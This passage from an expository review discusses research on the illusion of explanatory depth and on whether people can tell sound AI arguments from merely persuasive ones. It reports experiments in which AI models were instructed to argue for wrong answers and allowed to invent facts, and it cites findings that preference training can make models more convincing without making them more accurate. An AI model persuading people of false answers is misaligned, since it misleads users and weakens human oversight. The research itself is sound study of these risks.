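Experts show the illusion too, although they are good at spotting circular explanations in their own field. An engineer may overrate how completely she could explain a jet engine and still notice at once that someone else's explanation of it is circular. For choosing judges, the ability to spot circular explanations matters more than accurate self-assessment, though an overconfident engineer may stop checking too soon.

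If the illusion and receptivity have a common cause, the same people should tend to show both. PsyPost mentions earlier research that linked receptivity to overclaiming, or claiming to know more than one does. Researchers often measure overclaiming by mixing invented names or terms with real ones and counting how many invented ones people say they know. Overclaiming resembles the illusion of explanatory depth because in both, people mistake vague familiarity for knowledge. But recognising a name is much easier than explaining a mechanism, and someone could claim to know invented names without overestimating how well they understand zippers.

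A direct test would have the same people rate how profound meaningless sentences are, and how well they understand several devices before and after explaining them. Comparing only the first ratings of understanding with the profundity ratings would be misleading, because people who tick high numbers on any scale would appear to have both tendencies. Measuring how far the ratings of understanding drop after explaining would largely solve this, since that habit affects the ratings before and after alike. Independent markers could also score the explanations.

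### Choosing judges by a test score

An organisation that needs people to judge AI arguments might give applicants a reflection test, hoping that high scorers will be harder to impress with empty language. If reflection and receptivity are normally distributed and correlate at −0.33, an applicant above the median in reflection has about a 61 percent chance of being below the median in receptivity.

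The figure follows from some geometry. Let X be an applicant's reflection and Y their resistance to meaningless sentences, which is receptivity with the sign reversed. Both are in standard deviations from the average. Since they correlate at 0.33,

Y = 0.33X + 0.94Z

where Z stands for everything else that affects resistance and is unrelated to reflection. The number 0.94 is √(1 − 0.33²), which keeps the standard deviation of Y at 1.

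Now plot every applicant as a point, with X on the horizontal axis and Z on the vertical one. The points spread out evenly in all directions, so the share of applicants in any wedge around the centre depends only on its angle. Applicants with above-median reflection fill the right half of the plot, which covers 180 degrees. Those who also have above-median resistance fill a wedge of 90 degrees plus the angle whose sine is 0.33, which is about 19 degrees. Their share is 109/180, or 61 percent. For a correlation of size r, the general formula is

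½ + arcsin(r)/π

If 100 people apply and the organisation hires the 50 with the highest reflection scores, about 30 will come from the less receptive half of applicants and 20 from the more receptive half. Drawing lots would give about 25 of each, so the test helps somewhat. At the Japanese correlation of −0.05, it would be almost no better than drawing lots.

Better tests would help a little. Correcting for measurement error in Study 1 strengthens the correlation to about −0.42 and raises the 61 percent figure to 64 percent. Adding the synonym test to the reflection test has about the same effect, because the two tests overlap. The organisation could also hire only the top tenth on reflection. About 73 percent of those hired would then be below the median in receptivity, but the organisation would have to turn away nine in ten applicants.

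Measuring receptivity directly would be simpler than using the reflection test, but the scale is easy to cheat on. An applicant who has heard of it can get the best score by rating every sentence "not at all profound". Even honest scores would favour people with a high threshold for calling anything profound, who might reject good arguments along with bad ones. Including genuine quotations and using both sets of ratings would reduce these problems.

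The larger uncertainty is whether receptivity is related to how well people judge AI arguments. Pennycook, Erlandsson, Majima, Littrell and their colleagues compared people's ratings of short sentences with their test results, beliefs and views of themselves. Erlandsson and colleagues also offered to donate to charity if participants answered extra questions. People who told the two kinds of sentence apart were more likely to agree, so the ratings predict at least one behavior. But none of these researchers asked participants to judge a technical argument, so their results can't show that people who resist buzzword sentences are better at it.

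Even if reflection correlates with resistance to meaningless sentences, and that resistance correlates with good judgment of arguments, reflection may not correlate with good judgment. If the first correlation is 0.33 and the second is 0.5, the third could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.98. A strongly negative correlation seems unlikely, since people who check their first intuition ought to do better on many tasks, but the first two correlations can't rule it out.

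Technical arguments also go wrong in different ways from pseudo-profound statements. A wrong argument about a computer program usually has a clear meaning and a mistake in one step, such as a claim that a loop stops after ten rounds when it stops after nine. Because the words fit together, a judge can't find the mistake by sensing that they don't, and has to know how loops work and check the count. Even within a single subject, general knowledge may not be enough, just as basic science knowledge didn't make people more sceptical of the fake physics laws.

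A more direct way to choose judges is to test applicants on arguments like those they will see in the job, using questions with known answers. The organisation could then measure separately how well each applicant tells good arguments from bad ones and how readily they accept arguments in general. It could also ask how confident applicants are in each decision and compare that confidence with their accuracy.

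Such a test has to be fairly long. An applicant who accepts 69 percent of correct answers and 31 percent of incorrect ones has a d′ of 1.0. If the test has 20 answers of each kind, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.8, so an excellent judge and a nearly useless one could get the same score. With 100 of each kind, it runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. Preparing a test like this takes much more work than using ten pseudo-profound sentences, and somebody has to establish the right answers first. That may be impossible for the hardest questions, where judges are most needed, and the organisation would then have to assume that people who do well on easier questions also do well on those.

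## Do explanations from search engines and chatbots inflate the sense of understanding?

People who judge AI arguments on hard questions usually look things up or ask a chatbot to explain the parts they can't follow. A good explanation improves their understanding, but it may increase their sense of understanding even more, which would make them less likely to notice what they are missing.

### Knowledge that is a search away

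In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil tested whether searching online makes people think they can explain more themselves. In the basic experiment, some participants looked up answers to questions such as how a zipper works, while others answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects, such as the weather. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

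To check whether searchers were only counting on being able to search again, the researchers asked participants to pick the brain scan that would look most like their own while they answered such questions. Searchers chose pictures of more active brains, which suggests that they had their own knowledge in mind. Fisher later wrote that he and his colleagues had run nine experiments on this illusion.

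*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four experiments that repeated the comparison. People who searched for explanations were more confident in their ability to explain than people who read the same explanations without searching. The pictures on web pages did not cause the difference. In the last experiment, participants didn't search but saw a list of search results with short previews before they read the explanations. They were as confident as people who had searched.

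Eliseev and Marsh conclude that the previews make the full text feel familiar when readers reach it. They compare this to an old example from the psychologist Edward Titchener of someone who glances across a street, is briefly distracted, and then feels while crossing that they have already crossed it. On this account, seeing the preview matters more than searching. It is less clear why ratings also rise for unrelated subjects, since a preview about zippers doesn't make hurricanes familiar. Confidence may spread from one subject to another, just as doubt seems to spread after people fail to explain something.

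*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on doctors' self-assessment, lists six studies in which access to outside information inflated people's view of their own knowledge, and one, by Ferguson and colleagues, in which it did not. It adds that the mistake may be harmless if doctors can use the same sources at work. This may be only partly true of judges, because a judge with a search engine can look up any step that seems doubtful but has no reason to do so after wrongly feeling that they have followed the argument.

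### When somebody else understands

Unlike the searchers, who read something about zippers, participants in the experiments with made-up phenomena that Wilson describes read no explanation at all. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb published these experiments in 2016. One of the phenomena was a rock that glows without a light source. According to the abstract of their paper, *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, people in all four experiments rated their own understanding higher if scientists supposedly already understood the phenomenon.

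In the second experiment, ratings rose only when outsiders could get hold of the scientists' explanation. This is evidence against an innocent interpretation of the effect, that the scientists' success suggests people can understand why the rock glows, so readers might reasonably feel a little closer to understanding it themselves. A secret explanation is just as good a sign that the rock can be understood, but it did not raise ratings. The last two experiments gave further evidence against this interpretation, and against the possibilities that participants were guessing what the researchers wanted or had taken the statements to imply something more.

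The effect is small. The Association for Psychological Science's *Believing That Others Understand Helps Us Feel That We Do, Too* reports that people who read that scientists understood glowing rocks rated their own understanding at 1.90 on average, close to the bottom of the scale. They felt only slightly less ignorant than they would have otherwise. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, also found the effect in China, a more collectivist society than the United States.

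The philosophical paper *Too humble for words* argues that this confusion between what experts know and what we know ourselves is the likely cause of the original illusion of explanatory depth. If this is right, chatbots should have a particularly strong effect, since they can explain almost anything on request. Having one open might raise people's sense of understanding before they ask it anything. Researchers could easily test this with Sloman and Rabb's method, by telling some participants that a chatbot can explain the rock and others that it can't.

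### Asking a chatbot how zippers work

Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, tested the effect of a chatbot's actual answers. They gave 102 university students four general-knowledge questions, including how zippers work, and used ChatGPT to prepare a detailed explanation for each. One group questioned a customised version of ChatGPT, which replied with the prepared explanations. A second group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a third group received no explanations.

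The students then rated, on a 7-point scale, how good an explanation they could give, and gave a second rating after writing it. Ratings fell most in the chatbot group, by 0.54 points more than among the readers and 0.90 points more than among the students who got nothing.

The chatbot group also wrote shorter explanations than the readers. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on the same experiment, reports in its abstract that the chatbot group's explanations were also less accurate, based on human coders' ratings and text measures such as similarity in meaning. Both groups had received the same explanations, so asking the questions themselves did not help the chatbot group explain the answers.

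Each group had only about 34 of the 102 students, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Both differences have a standard error of 0.25, so the 95 percent interval is about 0.05 to 1.0 points for the comparison with the readers and 0.4 to 1.4 points for the comparison with the students who got nothing. The extra fall compared with the readers could therefore be very small. The readers' ratings fell 0.36 points more than those of the students who got nothing, but this difference could be due to chance if it is about as uncertain as the others.

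### What a larger fall can show

A larger fall doesn't necessarily show that the chatbot inflated the students' sense of understanding. Ratings can fall further because they start higher or because they end lower, and the abstracts report only the difference in the falls. These invented ratings show the two possibilities.

| Group | Before writing | After writing | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
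| Chatbot users who feel they understand more | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot users who explain less well | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

In the second row, the chatbot has inflated users' sense of understanding. In the third, chatbot users feel as knowledgeable as the readers but have learned less, which they discover when they write an explanation. Their confidence is misplaced in both cases, but the remedies would differ. Users in the third row need to read more carefully, while those in the second would overrate themselves even if they had read as carefully as everyone else. The less accurate explanations show that the third row accounts for at least part of the result.

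The two ratings also measured slightly different things. Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate their understanding both times, whereas Aslanov and Felmer asked students first how good an explanation they could give and then how good their written explanation was. A student who understood the zipper well but wrote two hurried sentences would be right to give a low second rating. Since the chatbot group wrote less, some of the larger drop in their ratings could reflect effort rather than a gap in their knowledge.

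The comparison with the students who got nothing has its own problem, because they probably gave low first ratings and someone who starts at 2 on a 7-point scale can't fall far. The comparison with the readers is better, but those groups also differed in more than one way. The chatbot users typed questions, saw the answers as a conversation and knew that the answers came from ChatGPT. To test whether knowing the source matters, researchers could tell some readers that ChatGPT wrote their text. If that is enough to raise the first rating, the effect resembles Sloman and Rabb's. If not, it has more to do with asking questions or with how carefully people read.

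### People who learned less and knew it

In a much larger project, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun found nearly the opposite pattern, with people who learned from a chatbot feeling that they had learned less than people who used web search. The project included seven experiments with 10,462 participants, according to the abstract of *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), published in *PNAS Nexus*. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes the usual design. Participants learned about a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, from either a chatbot or the links in a Google search. They could take as long as they liked, and then wrote advice on the topic to a friend.

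Chatbot users put less effort into the advice they wrote, and it was shorter and more generic, with fewer facts. A separate group of 1,501 people, who didn't know how the writers had done their research, rated the chatbot users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

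The difference between chatbot users and searchers remained in an experiment where both groups saw the same facts, so it wasn't simply that chatbot users had seen fewer. It also remained in an experiment where everyone used Google, with some participants reading its AI-written overview and others the ordinary results. Melumad attributes the difference to the work searchers do in choosing pages, interpreting them and combining what they find. Adding web links to a chatbot's answers didn't help, because people who already had a summary weren't motivated to open them.

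Aslanov and Felmer's students also learned less from a chatbot. Their results seem to conflict with Melumad and Yun's on how much people felt they had learned, but Aslanov and Felmer compared chatbot users with people who received a finished text, while Melumad and Yun compared them with people who had assembled their own answer from several pages. That work probably made the searchers feel they had learned a lot, and to some extent they had. Searching may also have inflated their confidence, as it did in Fisher's experiments. Chatbot users could therefore feel less knowledgeable than searchers and still overrate their own knowledge.

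The topic may also matter. Growing vegetables is largely a procedure, and people judge their knowledge of procedures fairly well. Participants might have been less modest about what they had learned if the topic had been how roots take up water.

Participants received the same payment however good their advice was, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. People with something at stake might question a chatbot more persistently or check its sources.

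### Seventeen right answers out of twenty

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) scored people's confidence against right answers, which neither of the projects above did. They could do this because they used 20 multiple-choice problems from the Law School Admission Test. In one problem, people read a short argument about lie detectors and choose what its author implies. In the first study, 246 Americans solved the problems with ChatGPT open beside them and had to send it at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

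People who took a test using ChatGPT estimated their scores at about 17 points on average but got about 13 (Dolan, 2025, *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*). They still scored about three points higher than people who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study. ChatGPT on its own scored higher than the people using it.

The second study had 452 participants and its own comparison group without AI. Fernandes and colleagues also offered a bonus to anyone who estimated their score correctly, but the AI users still overestimated. In the group without AI, the weakest participants overestimated most, the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern, while strong and weak participants with AI overestimated by similar amounts. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident in their answers and worse at estimating their scores.

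Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most participants sent ChatGPT only one message per problem, often by pasting in the question. This makes the result harder to interpret. If someone copies ChatGPT's answers, an estimate of 17 is mostly a guess about how good ChatGPT is at the test. They may have no illusion about their own understanding, and might admit they couldn't solve a single problem alone. Copying could also explain why overestimation was so uniform, since neither the score nor the estimate would then depend much on their own ability.

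Dolan mentions the illusion of explanatory depth as one possible cause, because a fluent explanation may make people think they have followed the reasoning. To test this, researchers could take ChatGPT away, have the same people predict how well they would do on similar problems, and then give them those problems.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) comes closer to this with an experiment on 704 people. Four groups had an AI assistant, three of them with added feedback or rewards, and a fifth group had none. Participants predicted how many items they would solve in a final test scored from 0 to 6. All five groups did better than they had predicted, by an average of 0.93 points in the group without AI and 0.53 to 0.68 points in the groups with it. Overall, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

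So AI users don't always overestimate themselves, though the averages are compatible with a small effect in the expected direction. Across the four AI groups combined, the average underestimate was 0.59, which is 0.34 less than in the group without AI (95 percent interval roughly 0.04 to 0.64). This calculation deserves less weight than the researchers' own test, because the idea for it came from looking at the averages. Even at the upper end of the interval, AI users would still have slightly underestimated themselves.

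The researchers also measured whether people were more confident when they were right. People without AI were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones about 75 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for people who had the assistant alone. Random confidence ratings would give 50 percent, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Fernandes and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI users were highly confident whether or not they were right.

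### Explanations of how an algorithm decides

People also use explanations to understand AI systems themselves, for instance to learn why a program turned down a loan. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and colleagues examined whether such explanations produce an illusion of explanatory depth. They studied 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers, none of them technical experts. Each explanation showed how much each piece of information had raised or lowered a single prediction, and participants had to work out from these explanations how the system behaved in general. Their sense of understanding fell when the researchers examined it, much as it does when people have to explain how a zipper works.

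An explanation of one prediction can easily give this impression. Someone who sees that a low income counted heavily against one applicant may conclude that the program relies mainly on income. But for the next applicant, the program may hardly use income because a large debt is enough to decide the outcome.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) studied whether a language model can make such explanations easier to follow. They showed 128 people charts and heat maps explaining AI predictions in seven situations, including credit risk, bike rentals and faulty circuit boards. Each person saw them once with only a short description and once with added text by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Half saw the version with the added text first.

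With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a 5-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The gain in felt understanding appeared in all seven situations and was largest among people with the least experience with such charts. Nearly all the gain in trust was statistically associated with the gain in felt understanding.

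Truss and colleagues measured only how well people felt they understood, and acknowledge that their design can't objectively measure actual understanding. The texts did contain useful information, such as what the colours in a heat map mean, so some of the gain may well be real. But according to the text about circuit boards, the heat map shows where the program detected something unusual, not why. Someone who has read it knows where to look on the board but not how the program works. A higher rating for "how the model works" could therefore reflect the same confusion of levels that occurs when people rate their understanding of a Bluetooth speaker.

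The link with trust could also have other explanations. The researchers had instructed the language model to mention improvements in accuracy where available, and the text about circuit boards reported that heat maps had helped inspectors find more defects, which is a good reason to trust the system whether or not one understands it. A group that read an equally long text with no information about the chart would help separate these effects. Without one, the experiment can't rule out that people responded to a fluent text as they respond to a mention of the brain. Asking participants to predict the program's next decision would show whether they had also learned something.

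### Scientists who use AI

Scientists are better trained than the participants in these experiments, and checking explanations is part of their job. But *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, a 2024 paper by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett, argues that AI could lead them to produce more while understanding less. The argument draws partly on research about borrowed knowledge. A scientist whose AI model predicts well may mistake the model's success for an understanding of what it predicts.

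Messeri and Crockett add two illusions that concern science as a whole. In an illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists think they are considering every hypothesis worth testing when they are considering only those their AI tools can test. For example, a psychologist who uses a language model in place of human volunteers can study opinions people put into words, but not how they behave in a crowd. In an illusion of objectivity, scientists think an AI tool has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and its makers' choices. If many laboratories adopt the same tools, fewer people will work in ways that could expose the mistakes those laboratories share.

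One objection is that scientists have such illusions without AI. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Richard Shiffrin, Stephen Stigler and Keil argue that nearly all scientific understanding is partial and that scientists usually believe theirs is deeper than it is. They think many researchers misunderstand even linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Precise models make this worse because they predict well, and people mistake successful prediction for an understanding of causes.

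Isaac Newton is one of their examples. In the 1690s he worked out which is most likely: at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. He correctly chose the first, which has a probability of about 67 percent, compared with 62 and 60 percent for the others. Although he had done the calculation himself, without a computer, the reason he gave in words was wrong. It failed the "what if" test because it would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

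The example weakens Messeri and Crockett's argument if they mean that AI creates a new kind of mistake, but AI could still make the old kind more common. To find out, researchers would have to compare scientists who analyse the same data with and without AI, asking both groups to explain the result and predict what would happen under other conditions. Messeri and Crockett did not run such a comparison and based their argument on theory and earlier research.

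Another objection is that science can make progress with partial understanding. Shiffrin and colleagues point out that aircraft makers test their designs in wind tunnels rather than rely on the equations of air flow alone. When such a test is available, a false sense of understanding does little harm, because the test exposes a flawed design. The worry is more serious in fields where nobody can run a decisive test and scientists have to judge an explanation by reading it.

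Messeri and Crockett's point about shared tools is harder to answer. An individual's illusion of understanding does limited damage if colleagues who work differently can notice it, as Stigler did with Newton's dice problem three centuries later. But if those colleagues asked the same model for an explanation, they could all get the same wrong one and take their agreement as confirmation.

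## Can people tell a sound AI argument from one that only convinces them?

A scientist who asks an AI model about an unfamiliar field often has only the model's explanation to judge the answer by. Researchers have put ordinary people in this position by showing them right and wrong answers from AI models, along with arguments for them. People who can recognise a sound argument should accept the right answers more often than the wrong ones.

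### Eight problems from an engineering exam

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high-school graduates to judge whether an AI model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. They had learned enough at school to follow an explanation, but most couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

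The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long text called a reasoning trace before it answers. Palod and colleagues divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other four saw the answer with either the full trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against the answer. Another model wrote the arguments afterwards. For the one-sided version, it was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.

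One problem asked for the value of

∫ x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) dx, from −π/2 to π/2.

R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The integral looks hard because of the exponential, which disappears when one adds the integrand's values at x and −x. The factor x² cos x is the same at both points, and 1/(1 + eˣ) and 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) add up to 1. That leaves the integral of x² cos x from 0 to π/2, which is a standard exercise.

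This answer contained no mistakes, so the argument against it was a list of mistakes that somebody might make, such as a wrong sign near the end that would turn −2 into +2. A reader who can't do the integral has to work out from the wording that these mistakes are only possibilities.

Palod and colleagues report the share of right answers each group accepted and the share of all answers it judged correctly. Half the answers were wrong, so the share of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from these two figures. Readers of the trace accepted 76 percent of right answers and judged 60.4 percent of all answers correctly, so they accepted 0.76 + 1 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552, or 55 percent, of wrong answers. The last three columns of the table are calculated this way, with d′ measuring discrimination and c measuring the acceptance threshold.

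| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided argument | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 |

Slightly different acceptance rates elsewhere in the paper would change these values of d′ and c by at most 0.07.

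### Persuasive, but perhaps also informative

In the table, people who read a trace or a one-sided argument had a lower threshold for accepting answers than people who saw only the answer, but they were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests a milder conclusion than that of Palod and colleagues, who call traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept more answers whether or not these are correct. If the trace had lowered the threshold to −0.42 and left d′ at 0.19, readers would have accepted about 70 percent of right answers and 63 percent of wrong ones. They actually accepted 76 percent of right answers and 55 percent of wrong ones.

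Neither reading is certain, because each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The trace group's d′ was 0.38 higher than the answer-alone group's (95 percent interval roughly −0.1 to 0.9). The threshold was 0.26 lower for the one-sided argument (interval about 0 to 0.5). Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if each person's eight judgments were independent.

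The paper's significance tests compare every other group only with the people who read arguments for and against, so they don't settle the question. That group judged more accurately than the people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than readers of the one-sided argument (p = 0.017). These tests allow for differences between participants and between problems. In a simpler comparison in the same appendix, the group that read both sides was 7.3 points more accurate than the group that saw only the answer, but the interval (−2.6 to 17.0) includes zero, so even the benefit of seeing both sides needs confirming.

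Palod and colleagues also measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3 percent for the answer alone, 43.9 percent for the one-sided argument, 41.9 percent for the trace and 40.9 percent for arguments on both sides. These figures contradict the claim in their introduction that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone.

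Seeing both sides seems to have helped people about as much as the trace did, without making them more willing to accept answers in general. That is an advantage when accepting a wrong answer would be harmful. But even in these groups, people judged only about 60 percent of answers correctly, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. A judge who knows less than the AI model is most like those who said they could not solve it. The table shows how often participants' judgments were correct.

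| What participants saw | Knew the solution | Might find it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| Summary of the trace | 79% | 52% | 57% |
| One-sided argument | 77% | 61% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 62% | 64% | 57% |
| Full trace | 64% | 62% | 59% |

People who didn't know the solution did no better than guessing when they saw only the answer. Those who couldn't solve the problem did somewhat better with the trace or with arguments for both sides, but scored 51 percent with the one-sided argument. For these readers, "persuasive but not informative" may fairly describe one-sided arguments, though not traces.

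People who said they knew the solution did worse when they saw the trace or both sides than when they saw only the answer. Reading a long argument may have led some of them to abandon what they knew. But people claimed to know the solution in only about a fifth of the judgments in the answer-alone group, so chance could also explain the difference.

### When an explanation feels helpful

After judging an answer, everyone who had seen an explanation said whether it helped them understand how the model reached that answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided argument (83 percent) and least often for the trace (56.5 percent). Yet the trace is the only one of these texts that R1 produced while working out its answer, and another model wrote the one-sided argument afterwards.

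The published percentages let us calculate how often the answer was right when people said the explanation helped. People said the trace helped in 113 of 200 judgments. They accepted 98 of those 113 answers, and 62 of the 113 were right. The next table gives the same calculation for every type of explanation.

| Explanation | Accepted, felt helped | Accepted, did not | Answer right, felt helped | Answer right, did not |
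|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided argument | 69% | 50% | 51% | 47% |
| Arguments for and against | 60% | 51% | 53% | 43% |
| Summary of the trace | 77% | 25% | 52% | 47% |
| Full trace | 87% | 36% | 55% | 44% |
| All together | 72% | 38% | 52% | 45% |

People accepted answers 34 percentage points more often when they felt helped, but those answers were only 7 points more likely to be right, a difference that could be due to chance. People relied heavily on this feeling, especially those who read the traces, though it may have been only a weak sign that an answer was right.

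Arguments both for and against an answer were an exception. People who felt helped by them accepted answers about 9 percentage points more often, and those answers were correct more often by about the same amount. Perhaps the argument against an answer can help readers reject it, whereas a one-sided argument can support only one conclusion.

The order of the questions makes it hard to know what caused what, because people decided whether the answer was correct before they said whether the explanation had helped. Those who had already accepted the answer may have been more inclined to say yes. They were also judging whether they knew how the model reached its answer, which is different from understanding the problem. A reader could follow every line of the integral and still not see why the exponential disappears.

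### Longer explanations, sources and contradictions

Longer explanations can also make people more confident in an AI's answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read AI models' explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models, including GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4o, had answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or short trivia questions.

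A model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer, which users normally don't see. A model might assign option C a probability of 46 percent, then explain it so fluently that a reader puts it at 95 percent. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. But the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. People used to models doing better on everyday questions could reasonably have expected higher accuracy.

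The second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares explanations of the same answers that differ in length and in how confident they sound. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, although the extra text did not make the answers any more likely to be right. When an explanation's wording matched the model's own confidence, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their ordinary explanations did not convey.

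*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional AI model called Theta. To separate the effects of explanations and sources, the researchers varied whether Theta's answers were right, whether they came with an explanation, and whether they included links to sources.

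Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. Sources must therefore have improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whether or not they also changed people's threshold for accepting an answer. Explanations lowered that threshold, but the rise in reliance on both kinds of answer isn't enough to tell whether they also improved people's ability to distinguish them.

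People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. An explanation would do this if, for example, it listed three Olympic Games in Paris and then said that the city had hosted two. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, so it is an unusually useful clue for people who know little, although a wrong argument can also be consistent. However, Kim and colleagues used contradictions that had arisen naturally in AI models' responses, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

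People who received an explanation, sources or both were more confident in their answers and less likely to ask follow-up questions. This is some evidence for Nguyen's worry that a feeling of clarity makes people stop looking for a better explanation, but it could also be because the explanation had answered their questions.

Kim and colleagues suspect that AI models explain themselves at length because people like it. Developers often train models on people's preferences between responses, so the features people like become more common. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that this kind of training can make a model better at convincing people that it is right without making it right more often. Palod and colleagues have since suggested that the same training may help explain why one-sided arguments persuade so well, though they did not test this.

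### Advisers who were always wrong

Outside such experiments, people can question a chatbot about its argument and learn from experience how reliable the chatbot is. Four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) let people do both. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

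In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It was told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and was allowed to make things up. Participants knew only that they had "an advisor" who might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested whether people still followed its advice.

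The third experiment included only advisers that had always been right or always been wrong before the fifth question. That question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average, and every adviser argued for the wrong answer to it. Some participants were told the correct answer after each earlier conversation, and others were not. The table shows how many people gave up their correct answer.

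| Adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, 48 percent of people followed the bad adviser and 38 percent followed the good one, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, people followed the good adviser much more often than the bad one. But following either adviser here always meant abandoning a correct answer. In an unweighted average of the two rows, about 44 percent of people abandoned the correct answer with feedback and 43 percent without it.

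Feedback helped people learn which adviser to believe, but it did not help them see what was wrong with an argument. It may even have made a normally reliable adviser more dangerous when it was wrong, since 67 percent of people who had learned how good its record was followed its wrong advice, compared with 38 percent of those who hadn't. Following a reliable adviser is usually sensible, but Jones and colleagues designed the fifth question so that doing so would lead to the wrong answer.

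People were easier to persuade when they were unsure. In the first two experiments, their confidence on the fifth question was just above 20 percent, and the adviser was sometimes right about it. With feedback, 95 percent adopted the adviser's answer when the adviser had always been right, 80 percent when it had been right half the time and 61 percent when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90, 88 and 89 percent. In the first experiment, accuracy on this question was 51 percent before the conversation and 47 percent afterwards.

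Participants noticed problems with the worse advisers but didn't act on them. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, people said the always-right adviser had made incorrect statements less often than the other two, but they still followed all three equally. In the first experiment, people rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, although 61 percent had just taken its advice.

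People followed the advisers partly because of the arguments, or at least the experience of discussing them, and not just because of the advisers' reputation. In the third experiment, 42 percent of participants who had a conversation gave up their correct answer on the last question, compared with 17 percent of those who received only a one-line hint naming an answer.

### When the truth had an advantage

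If people can detect unsound arguments, an adviser should persuade them of right answers more often than wrong ones. To test this, Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations from all four experiments in which an AI adviser disagreed with the participant and the adviser's track record did not indicate whether it was right this time. The advisers persuaded participants 81 percent of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71 percent when arguing for the wrong one.

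If we count being persuaded as accepting the argument, d′ is about 0.3, within the range found with the exam problems. The threshold for acceptance is much lower, with a c of about −0.7. The comparison is rough because these participants had already chosen the opposite answer and had to change their minds to count as persuaded.

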